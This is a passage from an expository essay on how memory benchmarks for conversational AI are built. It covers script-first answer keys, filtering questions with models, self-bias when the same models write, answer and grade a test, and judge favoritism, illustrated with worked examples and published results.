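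BEAM's place among the three orders is open to argument. Its plan exists before the text, as a script would, but a model wrote the plan, and a model also writes each answer after the chat is finished. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) compares nine published benchmarks with his own, based on abstracts and released material. He marks BEAM as not starting from the ground truth, rather than using his table's symbol for partial or unclear cases. That is fair if the test is whether the key was fixed before the text, but it groups BEAM with benchmarks that had no plan to check against.

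### Filling in questions from a script

Spencer's own benchmark leaves language models out of the answer key almost entirely. A program called the sampler first invents a user's life as a list of facts. The same starting number, or seed, always produces the same list. Each fact has the dates between which it is true, a class ranging from permanent to ephemeral, and a channel, which is whether the user states it in chat, writes it in an email or receives it in someone else's email.

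For Mara, the script and one of the question templates might look like this:

```
lease_start = "1 May"    true 3 March to 14 April    chat
lease_start = "15 May"   true from 14 April          chat

to appear in the chat of 14 April:  lease_start is now "15 May"

question: "When does my lease start?"
answer:   the value of lease_start on the day of the question
```

A second model, the renderer, writes a chat session or an email for each event, using a list of facts that the text must contain. Spencer uses Amazon's Nova Pro as the renderer and another company's models to answer the questions and mark the answers. A verifier then checks that every listed fact is in the text. If one is missing, the renderer tries again, and after several failures the text goes into the benchmark with a warning. The program fills in the questions and answers from the script, without using the text.

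This means some questions take almost no extra work. For six users with nine weeks of history, the program asks the same 108 questions after three, six and nine weeks, and the key gives the answers that were true on each date. Mara's question would have the key "1 May" in early April and "15 May" in May. A person working from the transcript would have to reread it for each date. The dates also allow questions about things that have expired, such as whether a user still has the cold they mentioned a month ago.

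Petrov and colleagues used the same order to build a test about splitting lunch bills. A generator produces events, each with a date, a place, the people present, the bill and who paid, and each event becomes a sentence or two of ordinary language. Questions ask who was there, or who owes whom how much. A program calculates the balances, so the answer key cannot contain a model's arithmetic mistakes.

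This neatness favors memory systems that turn prose back into a table, because the history is itself a table turned into prose. xmemory, the system that Petrov and colleagues sell, works this way and scored 95.2%, while the best of the other memory products reached 73.75%. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that the test especially suits systems like theirs and should not be taken to represent conversation in general. Spencer concedes that his generated users are tidier than real ones.

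His histories are also short. Answering from the whole text takes between 2,800 and 5,200 tokens per question, less than a third of an average LoCoMo conversation. A person could read that in about 15 minutes, so the script would save the most work on longer histories, where Spencer has not yet used it. For three of the 14 users with the shortest histories, he made the question sets by hand.

Even a correct script can produce an answer key that a careful assistant would not accept. When Spencer gave a model the entire text and had it answer 220 of the questions, the model failed five because it declined to state facts that appeared only in an email from someone else, such as a relative. Those facts are true in the script, but the assistant has only the sender's word for them, and an assistant that repeats whatever arrives by email is easy to deceive. Spencer dropped the five questions.

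### What the renderer adds

The verifier checks that the text contains the facts it should, but not whether the renderer added others. Spencer acknowledges this and reports one case in which the renderer made something up. He found it because a model given the full text failed to answer a question. This is a weak way to find inventions, because a model can answer correctly even when the text contains many unscripted details.

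Invented details do the most damage to questions whose answer key depends on something being absent. The script has no deposit, so the program writes "How much is my deposit?" with declining to answer as the correct response. If the renderer has Mara mention £900 to make the chat of 3 March more natural, a system that answers "£900" is correct but marked wrong. Counting questions have the same weakness. If the script has three viewings and the renderer adds a fourth, the key is still "three" and a system that counts four is marked wrong.

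Additions can also make a question easier, for example when the assistant sums up Mara's dates in a later session. The key is still correct, so checking the answers would not reveal the change.

Dates raise a related problem. Suppose the script puts Mara's last viewing on a Sunday, but the renderer has her say "last Saturday" in Thursday's chat. The program's answer key gives the Sunday, while a careful reader of the transcript would give the Saturday. Here the text is wrong and the key is correct, the reverse of the LoCoMo error, but a system that reads carefully loses the mark in both cases. The verifier prevents this only if it works out the date from the chat and compares it with the script, rather than just checking that the viewing is mentioned.

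Spencer leaves for future work a check in the other direction, which would count the statements in the rendered text that the script doesn't support. Memora's checks for extra information already do something similar. Until a builder has such a count, the share of wrong answer keys in a script-first benchmark is unknown. The LoCoMo audits aren't comparable because they cover a different kind of key.

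A protection that takes less work is to write the absences into the script. If the list for each of Mara's sessions includes "deposit: never mentioned", the verifier can search for a deposit and reject any session that mentions one. The builder knows which absences matter because the program has already written the questions that depend on them.

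## Filtering out bad questions with models

A generator can write a wrong answer key, a renderer can add details the script lacks, and people can read only part of a long history. Many builders therefore have language models answer the questions before publishing them, and use the results to decide which to discard. A model should answer a good probing question correctly when given the evidence turns, and fail to do so without them.

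"When does my lease start?" passes if a model answers "15 May" after reading turns 12 and 240 and can't name the date otherwise. The two tests have four possible outcomes:

| With the evidence | Without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The question depends on the evidence |
| Right | Right | The model can guess the answer or knew it already |
| Wrong | Wrong | The key is wrong, the evidence is missing, or the question is too hard for this model |
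| Wrong | Right | The evidence contradicts the key |

Figures from coding tasks suggest that the first test, whether a question can be answered with the right evidence, is not enough by itself. In *MemGym*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 7,690 questions about debugging sessions, and 6,365 passed. But 3,393 of those (53%) failed at least one further check, because a model could answer from a session about an unrelated project or because the question revealed its own answer.

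### ConvoMem's checks

Pakhomov and colleagues run both tests on finished conversations, using small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash:

1. Given only the conversations that contain the evidence, each model must answer correctly at least twice in a row.
2. Without those conversations, the models must fail.
3. If the evidence is spread over several conversations, a program removes one at a time. If the models can still answer with any one missing, the pipeline rejects the question.

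The third check would reject every question about an updated fact, because the latest update is enough to answer it. For example, a model without turn 12 still answers "15 May" from turn 240. For these questions, Pakhomov and colleagues require only that the final update be necessary. For questions the system should decline, "I don't know" counts as correct and any specific answer counts as wrong.

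Requiring two correct answers in a row is meant to rule out lucky guesses. This works when the answer is a date, but if two models each guess twice at a yes-or-no question, all four guesses are right 6% of the time (0.5⁴). In the checks without evidence, a lucky guess instead makes the filter reject a good yes-or-no question, because the question looks answerable without the conversation.

Fewer than 5% of ConvoMem's candidate questions pass every stage, so its 75,336 questions imply more than 1.5 million candidates. The low pass rate could mean that the checks are demanding or that the generator is poor, but it doesn't show that the surviving questions are good. As an invented example, suppose 3.5% of candidates are sound, and the checks pass 95% of those and 1.5% of the rest. Then 4.8% of candidates survive, and three in ten survivors are faulty. A person should therefore read a few hundred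 of the surviving questions.

The checks also show the models only the evidence, not the full history, so the question still passes if a filler conversation gives Mara a different lease date.

### Checking against the whole history

Spencer's open-book check covers that gap by giving a model the complete text. Of his 220 questions, 215 passed. He dropped the other five because the model did not treat statements in someone else's email as established facts.

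Without those five questions, the benchmark has fewer cases in which a system loses marks for caution, so a system that ignores all email from other people scores higher than it should. Spencer acknowledges this and says that a system's resistance to such attacks has to be judged together with how well it remembers legitimate messages.

An open-book check works best on short histories like Spencer's, because a model given a long history may fail a good question by missing the evidence. An open-book check with GPT-4o would have thrown out about 40% of LongMemEval's questions, although the model could answer most of them from the evidence sessions alone.

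The check also doesn't show where the model found the answer. If the assistant repeats both of Mara's dates in turn 245, a question meant to combine two sessions passes even though that one turn answers it. ConvoMem's removal check would detect the repetition if it were in one of the evidence conversations. To detect it anywhere, a builder has to remove the evidence turns from the full history and ask the question again.

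### Answers that need no conversation

A model can sometimes answer from what it learned in training. Spencer gives this as a reason for inventing every name in his benchmark, and cites a finding that leading models answer 70–85% of questions correctly when the names are real. The figure comes from an April 2026 pilot by Xu and colleagues, which tested research tasks, not conversations. Models without any memory of the documents scored 0.70 to 0.85 on questions about the content of academic papers and Wikipedia pages.

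No model learned Mara's lease date in training, so the figure is of little use for judging questions about private life. It matters more when a conversation includes public facts. If Mara mentions that she is moving to Vienna and later asks which river runs through her new city, a model needs to remember only the city. If she also mentions the Danube and later asks "Which river did I say I'd be living near?", the model may not need to remember anything, because the question has few likely answers for someone moving to a large European city.

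To deal with this, Xu and colleagues had a language model list the people, organizations, methods, numbers and years in the material and invent a substitute for each. A program then made the same replacements in the questions, answers, documents and distractors. After this change and some fixes to their checks, the average score without memory was 0.113.

No-memory scores were worse for the later, larger set of questions. A model without memory scored 0.33 on questions with three linked steps, 0.29 on those with four and 0.009 on those with five or six. The average, weighted by the number of questions, is about 0.27, which is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' statement that renaming brings the score close to zero. Their filter accepts questions with no-memory scores of up to 0.5, so some leakage was inevitable.

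Other answers are guessable because the question suggests them. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026), a study of ways to compress long conversations, quotes a LoCoMo question asking whether Caroline would be likely to own Dr Seuss books. A model that has never seen the conversation has at least an even chance of answering correctly. One attempt without the evidence won't reliably expose such questions. If a model guesses right 25% of the time, the chance of at least one correct guess is 68% in four attempts and 94% in ten.

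Questions that the system should decline are a special case, because a system with no memory at all gets them right. The first test is still somewhat useful for these questions, since a model that has seen the relevant conversation can go wrong by inventing a deposit for Mara. The second test is no use for them. ConvoMem has 14,910 questions that should be declined, a fifth of its total.

A reply to one of LoCoMo's unanswerable questions gets full marks if it contains the words "no information available", according to *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025). A program that printed this phrase in answer to all 1,986 LoCoMo questions would score 22%. *The Sleeping Agent* found that methods that deleted more of the conversation did better on the unanswerable questions. Cutting the conversation short scored between 0.72 and 0.86 on them.

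Testers can avoid the distortion by reporting the two kinds of question separately, as *H-Mem+* (2026) does for LoCoMo. One baseline had a word-overlap score of 0.38 on the 1,540 factual questions and correctly refused 357 of the other 446. A single overall average would have been 0.47. Builders could also ask each unanswerable question about two histories, such as one that never gives the amount of the deposit and one in which Mara says it is £900. A system that always declines would then be wrong half the time.

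A no-history control measures all these effects together. In Spencer's control, the system answered 125 of 825 questions correctly (15.2%), and the score hardly changed with the length of the history. He does not break the score down by question type, but it was about 15% for almost every user, or three questions in a set of 20. Three of the 20 question templates test whether the system declines to answer or refuses to repeat a false claim planted in an email, and a system with no memory passes those by default. Most of the 15.2% therefore probably comes from these three templates, and very little from guessing or prior knowledge.

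Such a floor affects the scores of weak systems most. If a system scores 50% overall and 15 of those points come from the floor, it answered only 41% of the remaining questions correctly (35 out of 85). A system that scores 94% overall answered 93% of them correctly.

### Questions that repeat their evidence

A question can pass both tests and still require very little memory. "When does my lease start?" shares a rare word, "lease", with turn 240, so a search for that word finds the turn without understanding what Mara meant. If the builder had Mara ask on 4 May, "Can I sleep at the new place next weekend?", the system would have to connect sleeping there with the lease. This version tests memory better, but its yes-or-no answer is easier to guess.

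*NoLiMa* (2025) measured how much shared wording helps models by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking about it in different words. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half their short-text scores. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may lose less.

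The Yuki question also shows that two remedies can conflict. Answering it requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden, so replacing both names with invented ones would make the question unanswerable. Everyday links avoid this conflict, because recognizing that someone with a broken ankle shouldn't go hiking requires no knowledge of any particular person or place.

People's messages often share no wording with later questions about them. In *Where Did the Evidence Go?*, Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko (2026) examined REALTALK, a set of ten conversations that real people held over 21 days. For questions that need several pieces of evidence, 63.3% of the evidence turns had no content word in common with the question. This figure somewhat overstates the gap because their count treats "start" and "starts" as different words. It also covers only these 108 questions, for which each turn may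 supply just part of the answer. A standard combination of word search and meaning-based search delivered only 114 of the 327 evidence turns to the model writing the answers.

Builders can also filter out questions that too closely resemble the remark they depend on. The LoCoMo-Plus benchmark (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Locomo-Plus*) adds questions that depend on something a speaker only implied. For example, a user preparing for an exam says they want to avoid distractions, and much later asks whether to start a new TV series. A language model writes each pair of remark and question, and a program discards pairs that are too similar in wording or meaning. People check the pairs before and after this step, and the remaining pairs go into LoCoMo's conversations.

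All the systems tested scored 23 to 46 points lower on these questions than on LoCoMo's own. GPT-4o fell from 63.0% to 21.1%. Some of the drop has nothing to do with wording, because the new questions don't ask for a fact and the judge marks whether the advice fits the user's situation. By September 2026, *JustMem* (2026) had reached 62.6% on the 401 new questions, against 31.7% for the best other system it tested.

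A similarity filter also biases the comparison between systems. The filter for LoCoMo-Plus uses the same kinds of word and meaning matching as many memory systems, so it removes the questions that those systems would answer most easily. Three baselines that search in this way scored between 12% and 16%, partly because of this filtering and partly because the questions are hard, since GPT-4o did poorly even with the full conversation in its prompt.

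Xu and colleagues' filter for research tasks more openly favors notes over full documents. It keeps a question only if a model does at least as well with a short set of correct notes as with all the documents, and it drops questions that the model answers too well from the documents. If notes then beat reading everything, the result would partly reflect how the questions were selected.

### What a filter removes

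A small model given the evidence may still fail a question because the question is faulty or because it is hard, so discarding every question it fails makes the benchmark easier. Suppose a builder has 500 easy and 500 hard candidates, all sound, and the filter passes 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. That leaves 450 easy questions and 100 hard ones, so the hard share falls from 50% to 18%.

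A rule like ConvoMem's can easily produce such rates. If two models must each answer correctly twice in a row, a question each gets right 97.5% of the time passes about 90% of the time (0.975⁴ ≈ 0.90), while one each gets right two-thirds of the time passes only about 20% of the time.

The shift can shrink the measured difference between systems. Suppose two systems each answer 95% of the easy questions correctly, but one answers 60% of the hard ones correctly and the other 30%. On the original 1,000 candidates they would score 77.5% and 62.5%. On the 550 questions that pass the filter they would score 88.6% and 83.2%, so the gap falls from 15 points to about 5.

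ConvoMem's question counts are consistent with filtering having removed hard questions. It has 10,000 questions that can be answered from one of the assistant's messages, but only 16 that need six. For preferences, it has 4,982 questions with one piece of evidence and 97 with two. Its builders may also have generated fewer complicated questions to begin with.

*TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses templates to write exam questions about data such as heart recordings and share prices, and has models of varying strength answer them. It discards a question template if weaker models do better than stronger ones, and keeps it if scores rise with strength or if every model does badly. Keeping templates on which every model does badly preserves hard questions, but it can also keep questions with wrong answer keys, so the system relies on a separate model to judge whether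 each template is valid.

A conversation benchmark could combine the two approaches. When small models fail a question, the builder gives the same evidence to a much stronger one. If its answer matches the key, the question is probably sound but hard, and the builder keeps it. If the answer doesn't match, a person reads the evidence. The LoCoMo question with the answer "Ferrari 488 GTB" would have gone to a person, because no model could get that name from the conversation. The stronger model should come from a different developer than the generator, or it may share the generator's mistakes.

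### Should a memory question be easy?

Pakhomov and colleagues defend easy questions on the grounds that "we test memory systems, not reading comprehension." They want even basic models to answer every question correctly when given the evidence, so that any later failure must come from not finding the evidence rather than from an ambiguous question or a weak model.

The argument is good when the aim is to compare ways of storing and finding facts, with the same model writing the answers each time. A developer choosing between two search methods gains little from questions that the answering model would get wrong either way. The argument is weaker when a benchmark is meant to measure how well an assistant uses what it was told, because using the evidence can be the difficult part. For example, working out that Mara corrected her lease date six weeks after first giving it requires reasoning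 about time. Filtering with small models would tend to remove such questions, because small models make mistakes with dates.

*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) reports that 17 models given the correct current facts about the user still scored only 81.6% to 96.5% on AMemGym, a benchmark of personalized conversations. On the paper's own benchmark, models with the right information answered nearly all the plain questions. Most of the remaining errors came in tasks where the assistant had to act, for example by combining a user's preferences with a procedure and passing the right values to a tool. The defence therefore suits plain questions much better than tasks.

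ConvoMem doesn't fully meet its own standard either. With the shortest histories in the prompt, a model correctly answered about 95% of questions about user facts, but only 82% of questions in which the user never refers back to the relevant fact, like the one about the broken ankle. With 300 conversations, accuracy on the latter fell to about 63%. Of the 37 points lost at that length, 18 were already lost when there was almost nothing to search through. Passing the filter doesn't guarantee reliable answers, since models that answer a question correctly 80% of the time will still get it right in all four attempts 41% of the time.

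Builders can instead keep the hard questions and publish two scores for each answering model, one with the evidence alone and one with the full history. LongMemEval reports both scores for GPT-4o, and they show that about two thirds of the model's errors came from the length of the history.

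## When the same models write, answer and grade

A benchmark is circular when the models that write, answer and grade it depend on one another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. Suppose the generator miscounts, and the answer key records that Mara corrected her lease date five weeks after first giving it, when the right answer is six. A system that runs on the same model may well miscount in the same way and be marked correct, while a system that counts correctly is marked wrong. If the same model is also the judge, it is unlikely to detect the error in the key. Filtering the questions with models beforehand does not help if those models make the same error.

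A score can suffer from three such dependences:

| Dependence | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Between generator and tested model | The generator and its close relatives score too high, because the questions suit them and they repeat the key's mistakes |
| Between generator and judge | Mistakes in the key go unnoticed, and replies that resemble the generator's own get the benefit of the doubt |
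| Between a benchmark and its authors' system | The system beats its rivals by more than it would on other tests |

The dependence between a benchmark and its authors' system can arise even if people write every word.

### The self-advantage contrast

Measuring how much a model gains on its own questions takes at least two generators. Each writes a set of questions, and every tested model answers every set. Here are invented scores for two models:

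| | A's questions | B's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 |
| Model B | 72 | 74 |

A wins by 8 points on its own questions and loses by 4 on B's, so the winner depends on who wrote the test. The self-advantage contrast measures this swing:

(80 − 70) − (72 − 74) = 12 points

The first bracket is A's score on its own questions minus its score on B's. A's general ability raises both scores, so it cancels, and B's cancels in the second bracket in the same way. If A's questions are easier for both models, subtracting one bracket from the other removes that effect too. This leaves A's advantage on its own questions plus B's advantage on its own.

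The four scores do not show how the 12 points divide between A and B. If each model gains 6, A is the better model by 2 points. If A gains all 12, B is better by 4. Adding a third model that also writes a set of questions makes it possible to work out each model's advantage separately, because the three pairs of models give three contrasts.

The contrast combines four scores, so it is noisier than any one of them. With 500 questions in each set, chance alone would typically move it by about 4 points, so a 12-point contrast would be a clear result but a 5-point contrast would not.

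A conversation benchmark can be rebuilt with a different model writing the history, or with a different model writing the questions and answer key. The original model and its replacement should work from the same plan, so that Mara's lease, for example, changes on the same day in both versions.

### How much models gain on their own questions

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a grid of this kind with seven models, each of which wrote tests and took every model's tests. The tests were short questions in mathematics and language understanding, not conversations. To compare tests of different difficulty, they divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group, which gave a relative score. They defined self-bias as a model's relative score on its own test minus its relative score on a human-written one.

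Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that normally matches a group average of 70% would therefore score about 77% on its own mathematics test.

The figures for single models can mislead, because some models had probably seen the human-written questions in training. A statistical check flagged two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Such models do unusually well on the human-written test, so they seem to do badly on every generated test, including their own. The averages are safer because the seven models also served as the reference group. Their relative scores therefore average exactly one on any test, and lower scores for the flagged models are offset by higher scores for the others. The self-advantage contrast avoids the problem because it needs no human-written test.

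Yuan and colleagues then changed one element of the tests at a time to see where the advantage came from:

| What the tested model supplied | What stayed independent of it | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording | Human questions and answers | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| The choice of questions | Wording and answers, from OpenAI's o3-mini in place of people | 0.025 | 0.008 |
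| The answer key | Human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The three effects overlap, so they add up to more than the totals. Wrong answer keys account for most of the advantage, about two thirds of the sum in mathematics and four fifths in language understanding. The row on the choice of questions is the least certain, because o3-mini is related to two of the seven models.

For conversation benchmarks, this is another reason to prefer the script-first method to a key that a model writes from the transcript.

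A short proof in the paper explains why models, on average, match their own answer keys more often than each other's. Suppose model A answers "six weeks" 90% of the time and "five weeks" 10% of the time, while model B answers "six weeks" 60% of the time and "five weeks" 40%. Each writes a key by giving one answer, then takes the test by answering again. A matches its own key 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and B matches its own 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Either matches the other's key 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). On average, they match their own keys 67% of the time and each other's 58%.

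The 9-point difference is half the sum of the squared differences between the two models' probabilities, so it can never be negative. It compares averages, though, and B matches A's key more often than its own. The contrast is still positive, at (82 − 58) − (58 − 52) = 18 points.

If A and B gave each answer equally often, the difference would be zero no matter how often they were wrong, so a difference near zero does not show that the answer key is right.

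### Generated questions with human answers

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write the questions but got the answers from people. They used the model to recreate two human-written reading tests based on Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negated statement implies, and DROP has questions that require counting, comparing or arithmetic. CondaQA repeats each question for edited versions of its passage, such as one where the negation applies to something else, so a model that guesses from surface wording will get some versions wrong.

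GPT-4 Turbo did poorly with the instructions written for human crowdworkers, so the researchers wrote new prompts over several rounds. In the final version, the model wrote eight questions for each passage and kept the first that passed a series of model checks. One researcher then judged 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid under the original guidelines.

Sixteen language-processing researchers compared generated and human-written items, shown in random order, and often preferred the generated ones. For passages that reword a negation, they chose the generated version 32% of the time and the human one 19%, and called the rest ties. They probably preferred the generated items because these were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely, while the human writers had interpreted the instructions more freely.

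Three people answered each generated question, and a question stayed in only if at least two agreed. Five models then took both versions of each test. The CondaQA columns show accuracy, and the DROP columns show word overlap with the reference answer:

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the generator) | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
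| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The generated questions were easier for every model, by about 7 points on average for CondaQA and 21 for DROP. The models' ranking stayed the same on DROP, but on CondaQA GPT-4o went from last place to first and Llama fell from first to third.

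GPT-4 Turbo, the generator, had no clear advantage over the other models. It gained 3 points on CondaQA, against an average of 8 for the others, and 23 on DROP, against 20. People wrote the answer key here, so this result fits the breakdown by Yuan and colleagues, in which most of the self-bias comes from wrong keys.

Results on a stricter score, which counts a CondaQA question only if the model answers it correctly for all four versions of the passage, hint at a family advantage. The three OpenAI models scored 6 to 11 points higher on the generated version, while Qwen lost 1 point and Llama lost 15. But the percentages are consistent with sets of only 43 and 44 questions, so a single question is worth more than two points. Only two models came from outside OpenAI, and Llama's drop may be due more to Llama itself than to an advantage for OpenAI's models.

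Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated questions were easier for models because they may follow systematic patterns or lack the creativity of human-written ones. As partial evidence, they note that the human-written CondaQA questions were much longer. The rules also differed, because the people who wrote DROP had to find questions that an older model could not answer, and GPT-4 Turbo did not have to do this. Dropping generated questions on which people disagreed probably removed some hard ones too. But both human-written tests have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training, and the real gap in difficulty could be larger than the measured one.

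Probing questions are also reading comprehension questions, but about a much longer text. If a builder checks only whether they are valid, the benchmark could therefore be too easy and rank models differently from one written by people.

### Judges and their relatives

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models acting as judges recognize and favor their own text, and Yuan and colleagues cite similar findings. A judge has little room for favoritism when the answer key is a date, since a reply either gives that date or does not. Rubrics leave more room, as in ConvoMem's questions about preferences, where the judge decides whether advice suits the user. If one model writes the rubric, gives the advice and judges it, different but equally good advice may lose marks.

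The judge may also favor a sibling, meaning another model from the same company. The data for a large engineering benchmark allow a rough check. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, generated 57,750 questions with written reference answers and tested seven models on about a tenth of them:

| Role | Models |
|---|---|
| Writes questions and reference answers | GPT-5 Mini |
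| Checks a random 10% of them | GPT-5.1 |
| Take the test | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Judge the answers | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 Mini, Mistral Small 3 |

Three judge models compared each answer with the reference and scored it from 1 to 5, and the final score was the average of the three. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores averaged 0.41 points below the overall mean, GPT-4.1 Mini's 0.12 above it and Mistral Small 3's 0.29 above it. These offsets were consistent across the seven tested models, and the ranking did not depend on the judge.

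A judge that is equally harsh to every model does not affect the ranking. Favoritism would show up as a change in that harshness for a related model, for example if GPT-4.1 Mini were more generous to GPT-5 than to the others. The results are therefore evidence against a large family effect, but not against a small one. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 4.30, so 0.03 extra points from Claude Haiku 4.5 would add 0.01 to the average, enough to explain their order. Naser and colleagues treat the two models as tied, which is the safe reading.

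A benchmark builder can measure this effect with the same contrast as before, comparing judges instead of generators. Judges A and B both grade the answers of models A and B, and the contrast shows how much each judge favors its own answers.

### Do the defences hold?

Naser and colleagues respond to the objection that model-written benchmarks are circular, giving several reasons to think the circularity does little harm. Builders of conversation benchmarks could give the same reasons.

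They argue that ERI measures how models compare, and that mistakes in the reference answers affect all models equally and so cannot distort the ranking. This is true only if every model is equally likely to repeat the mistakes. Suppose 60 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers, and model A answers 80% of the other 940 correctly while model B answers 82%. If A is related to the generator and repeats 40 of the 60 mistakes, while B repeats 10, A scores 79.2% and B 78.1%, so the weaker model ranks higher.

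On ERI, GPT-5 came first with 4.48 points, 0.17 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4. It may well be the best of the seven models at engineering, but it may also have had an advantage as the only one from the company whose model wrote the questions. Separating these explanations would take a second set of questions, for example one written by a Claude model.

They also say that the generator, the tested models and the judges share no training pipeline. But OpenAI models appear in every role, and each of the three judges is related to at least one of the tested models. Even models from different companies have learned from much of the same public text, so they are likely to share some mistakes.

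Yuan and colleagues had each generator reconsider its answer keys after seeing the other generators' answers. The share of correct keys, as judged by o3-mini, rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so about seven in eight errors remained. The experiment does not show whether the generators stuck to their own answers or the others had made the same mistakes.

The remaining arguments rest on agreement among GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. All three scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the questions, and Naser and colleagues take this as a sign that those reference answers are sound. They reason that if a reference answer were wrong, at least one strong model would answer differently and lose marks. The strong models scored 3 or below on only 1.7% of questions, which Naser and colleagues call an upper bound on the share of invented reference answers.

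The true share of wrong reference answers could be higher than 1.7%, because a wrong answer that the strong models share gets high marks and is not flagged. If strong models disagree with a wrong reference answer only a quarter of the time, 1.7% flagged would mean 6.8% wrong. Some of the flagged questions may be hard ones with correct reference answers, which would lower the estimate. Nearly 30% of the questions fall between the two groups, and an answer with one different number in an otherwise matching explanation could easily end up there.

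Naser and colleagues add that small models beat the strong ones on fewer than 0.1% of questions. A small model would beat a strong one if it repeated an invented answer that the strong one corrected. But the model most likely to repeat an answer invented by GPT-5 Mini is the larger GPT-5, which is one of the strong models.

Agreement between models is a better sign that an answer is correct in a conversation benchmark, because the evidence is in the text and the models need not rely on their beliefs about engineering. They can still make the same reading mistakes, such as giving the earlier of Mara's two lease dates or counting back to the wrong Saturday.

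Having experts check a random sample of answer keys is more informative than any of these arguments, and Naser and colleagues plan to do so. The sample need not be large. In 200 questions, experts would expect to find three or four wrong keys if the true rate is 1.7%, and about 14 if it is 6.8%.

### Rotating generators and separating families

Some builders reduce circularity by using several models to generate the benchmark. For ConvoMem, Pakhomov and colleagues pick a model at random at each generation step, mainly from the Gemini and GPT-4 families, so that the benchmark does not favor any one model. But when they test how well models answer with the full history in the prompt, all three models are versions of Gemini 2.5. Gemini models therefore wrote much of the benchmark and also answer it, which may inflate the scores.

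Rotating the question writers spreads the advantage without removing it. If a model gains 6 points on questions written by its own family, and two families each write half of the benchmark, models from either family gain 3 points overall and models from a third family gain none. The comparison between the first two families is fair, but the third family is at a 3-point disadvantage.

When more models generate a test, each model family contributes a smaller share of the questions. In mathematics, Yuan and colleagues measured an average self-bias of 0.121 for ordinary generated tests. Having the generators pool their topics, rephrase each other's questions and reconsider their answer keys lowered this only to 0.100. Mixing questions from several generators then lowered it to 0.022. With seven generators instead of three, the mixture's self-bias fell from 0.031 to 0.008. The mixture's ranking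 of models was also closer to that of the human-written test, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.79 for ordinary generated tests.

A further refinement lowered self-bias to 0.014 by giving less weight to generators whose tests produce different estimates of the models' ability than the mixture does. This works if the majority is right, but when most generators share a mistake, a generator that avoids it loses weight. The whole procedure uses about 30% more tokens.

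Mixing models removes the advantage of any one model, but the benchmark can still mark many correct answers wrong because errors remain in the answer keys. After all the corrections, o3-mini still judged about one key in nine to be wrong.

The alternative is to test only models unrelated to the generator. Gwiazda and colleagues generated their time-series questions with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The drawback is that Claude models can't be compared fairly with others on this test. Spencer's benchmark only partly separates the roles, because the same company made the models that answer the questions and the models that grade the answers.

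Gwiazda and colleagues also tried to show that the choice of generator makes no difference. They replaced Claude with DeepSeek V3.2 and had a jury of three models rate the questions on qualities such as clarity. The average ratings for the two generators were within one standard deviation of each other, so they concluded that their pipeline is robust to this choice. But individual ratings vary far more than averages do, so two averages could differ reliably and still be within one standard deviation. They also did not compare the tested models' scores on the two versions. Even that comparison could not have shown whether models do better on questions written by a model from the same company, because none of the tested models came from Anthropic or DeepSeek.

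Their check on the juries has a simpler flaw. They drew juries of three from a pool of five models and found that most juries' ratings were at least moderately correlated. But any two such juries share at least one member, and most pairs share two. If the five models' ratings were uncorrelated and equally spread out, the average correlation between two juries would still be about 0.56.

Gwiazda and colleagues introduced another kind of circularity by removing templates on which weaker models beat stronger ones. GPT-5 then beat GPT-4o on all five datasets, which they take as confirmation that the benchmark distinguishes between models. Part of this result comes from the filtering.

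A builder who rotates generators can get the benefits of both approaches by recording which model family wrote each question. Testers can then report every model's score on each family's questions, and readers can calculate the contrast themselves. ConvoMem's method makes this harder, since one model may invent a situation, another may write the evidence and a third may write the conversation around it.

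Many papers on memory compare several systems that use the same answering model. Any advantage that model has on questions written by its own model family raises all the systems' scores by roughly the same amount, so their ranking may be right even if the scores are too high.

### Benchmarks shaped to their authors' system

Using different models to write, answer and grade a benchmark does not help when the benchmark suits the system its authors are proposing. The lunch-bill test by Petrov and colleagues, for example, suits their own product.

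*CogCanvas* (Tao An, 2026) is a clearer case because the paper also tests its system elsewhere. CogCanvas is a memory system in which a model reads the conversation and stores notes of five types: decisions, to-dos, key facts, reminders and insights. Each note includes a quotation from the conversation. The test conversations have 50 turns and four planted facts, each a key fact, a decision, a reminder or an insight. In one, the user asks the assistant to "use type hints everywhere", a rule about how to write code. The questions come after turn 40, when the test setup has discarded or compressed the early part of the conversation.

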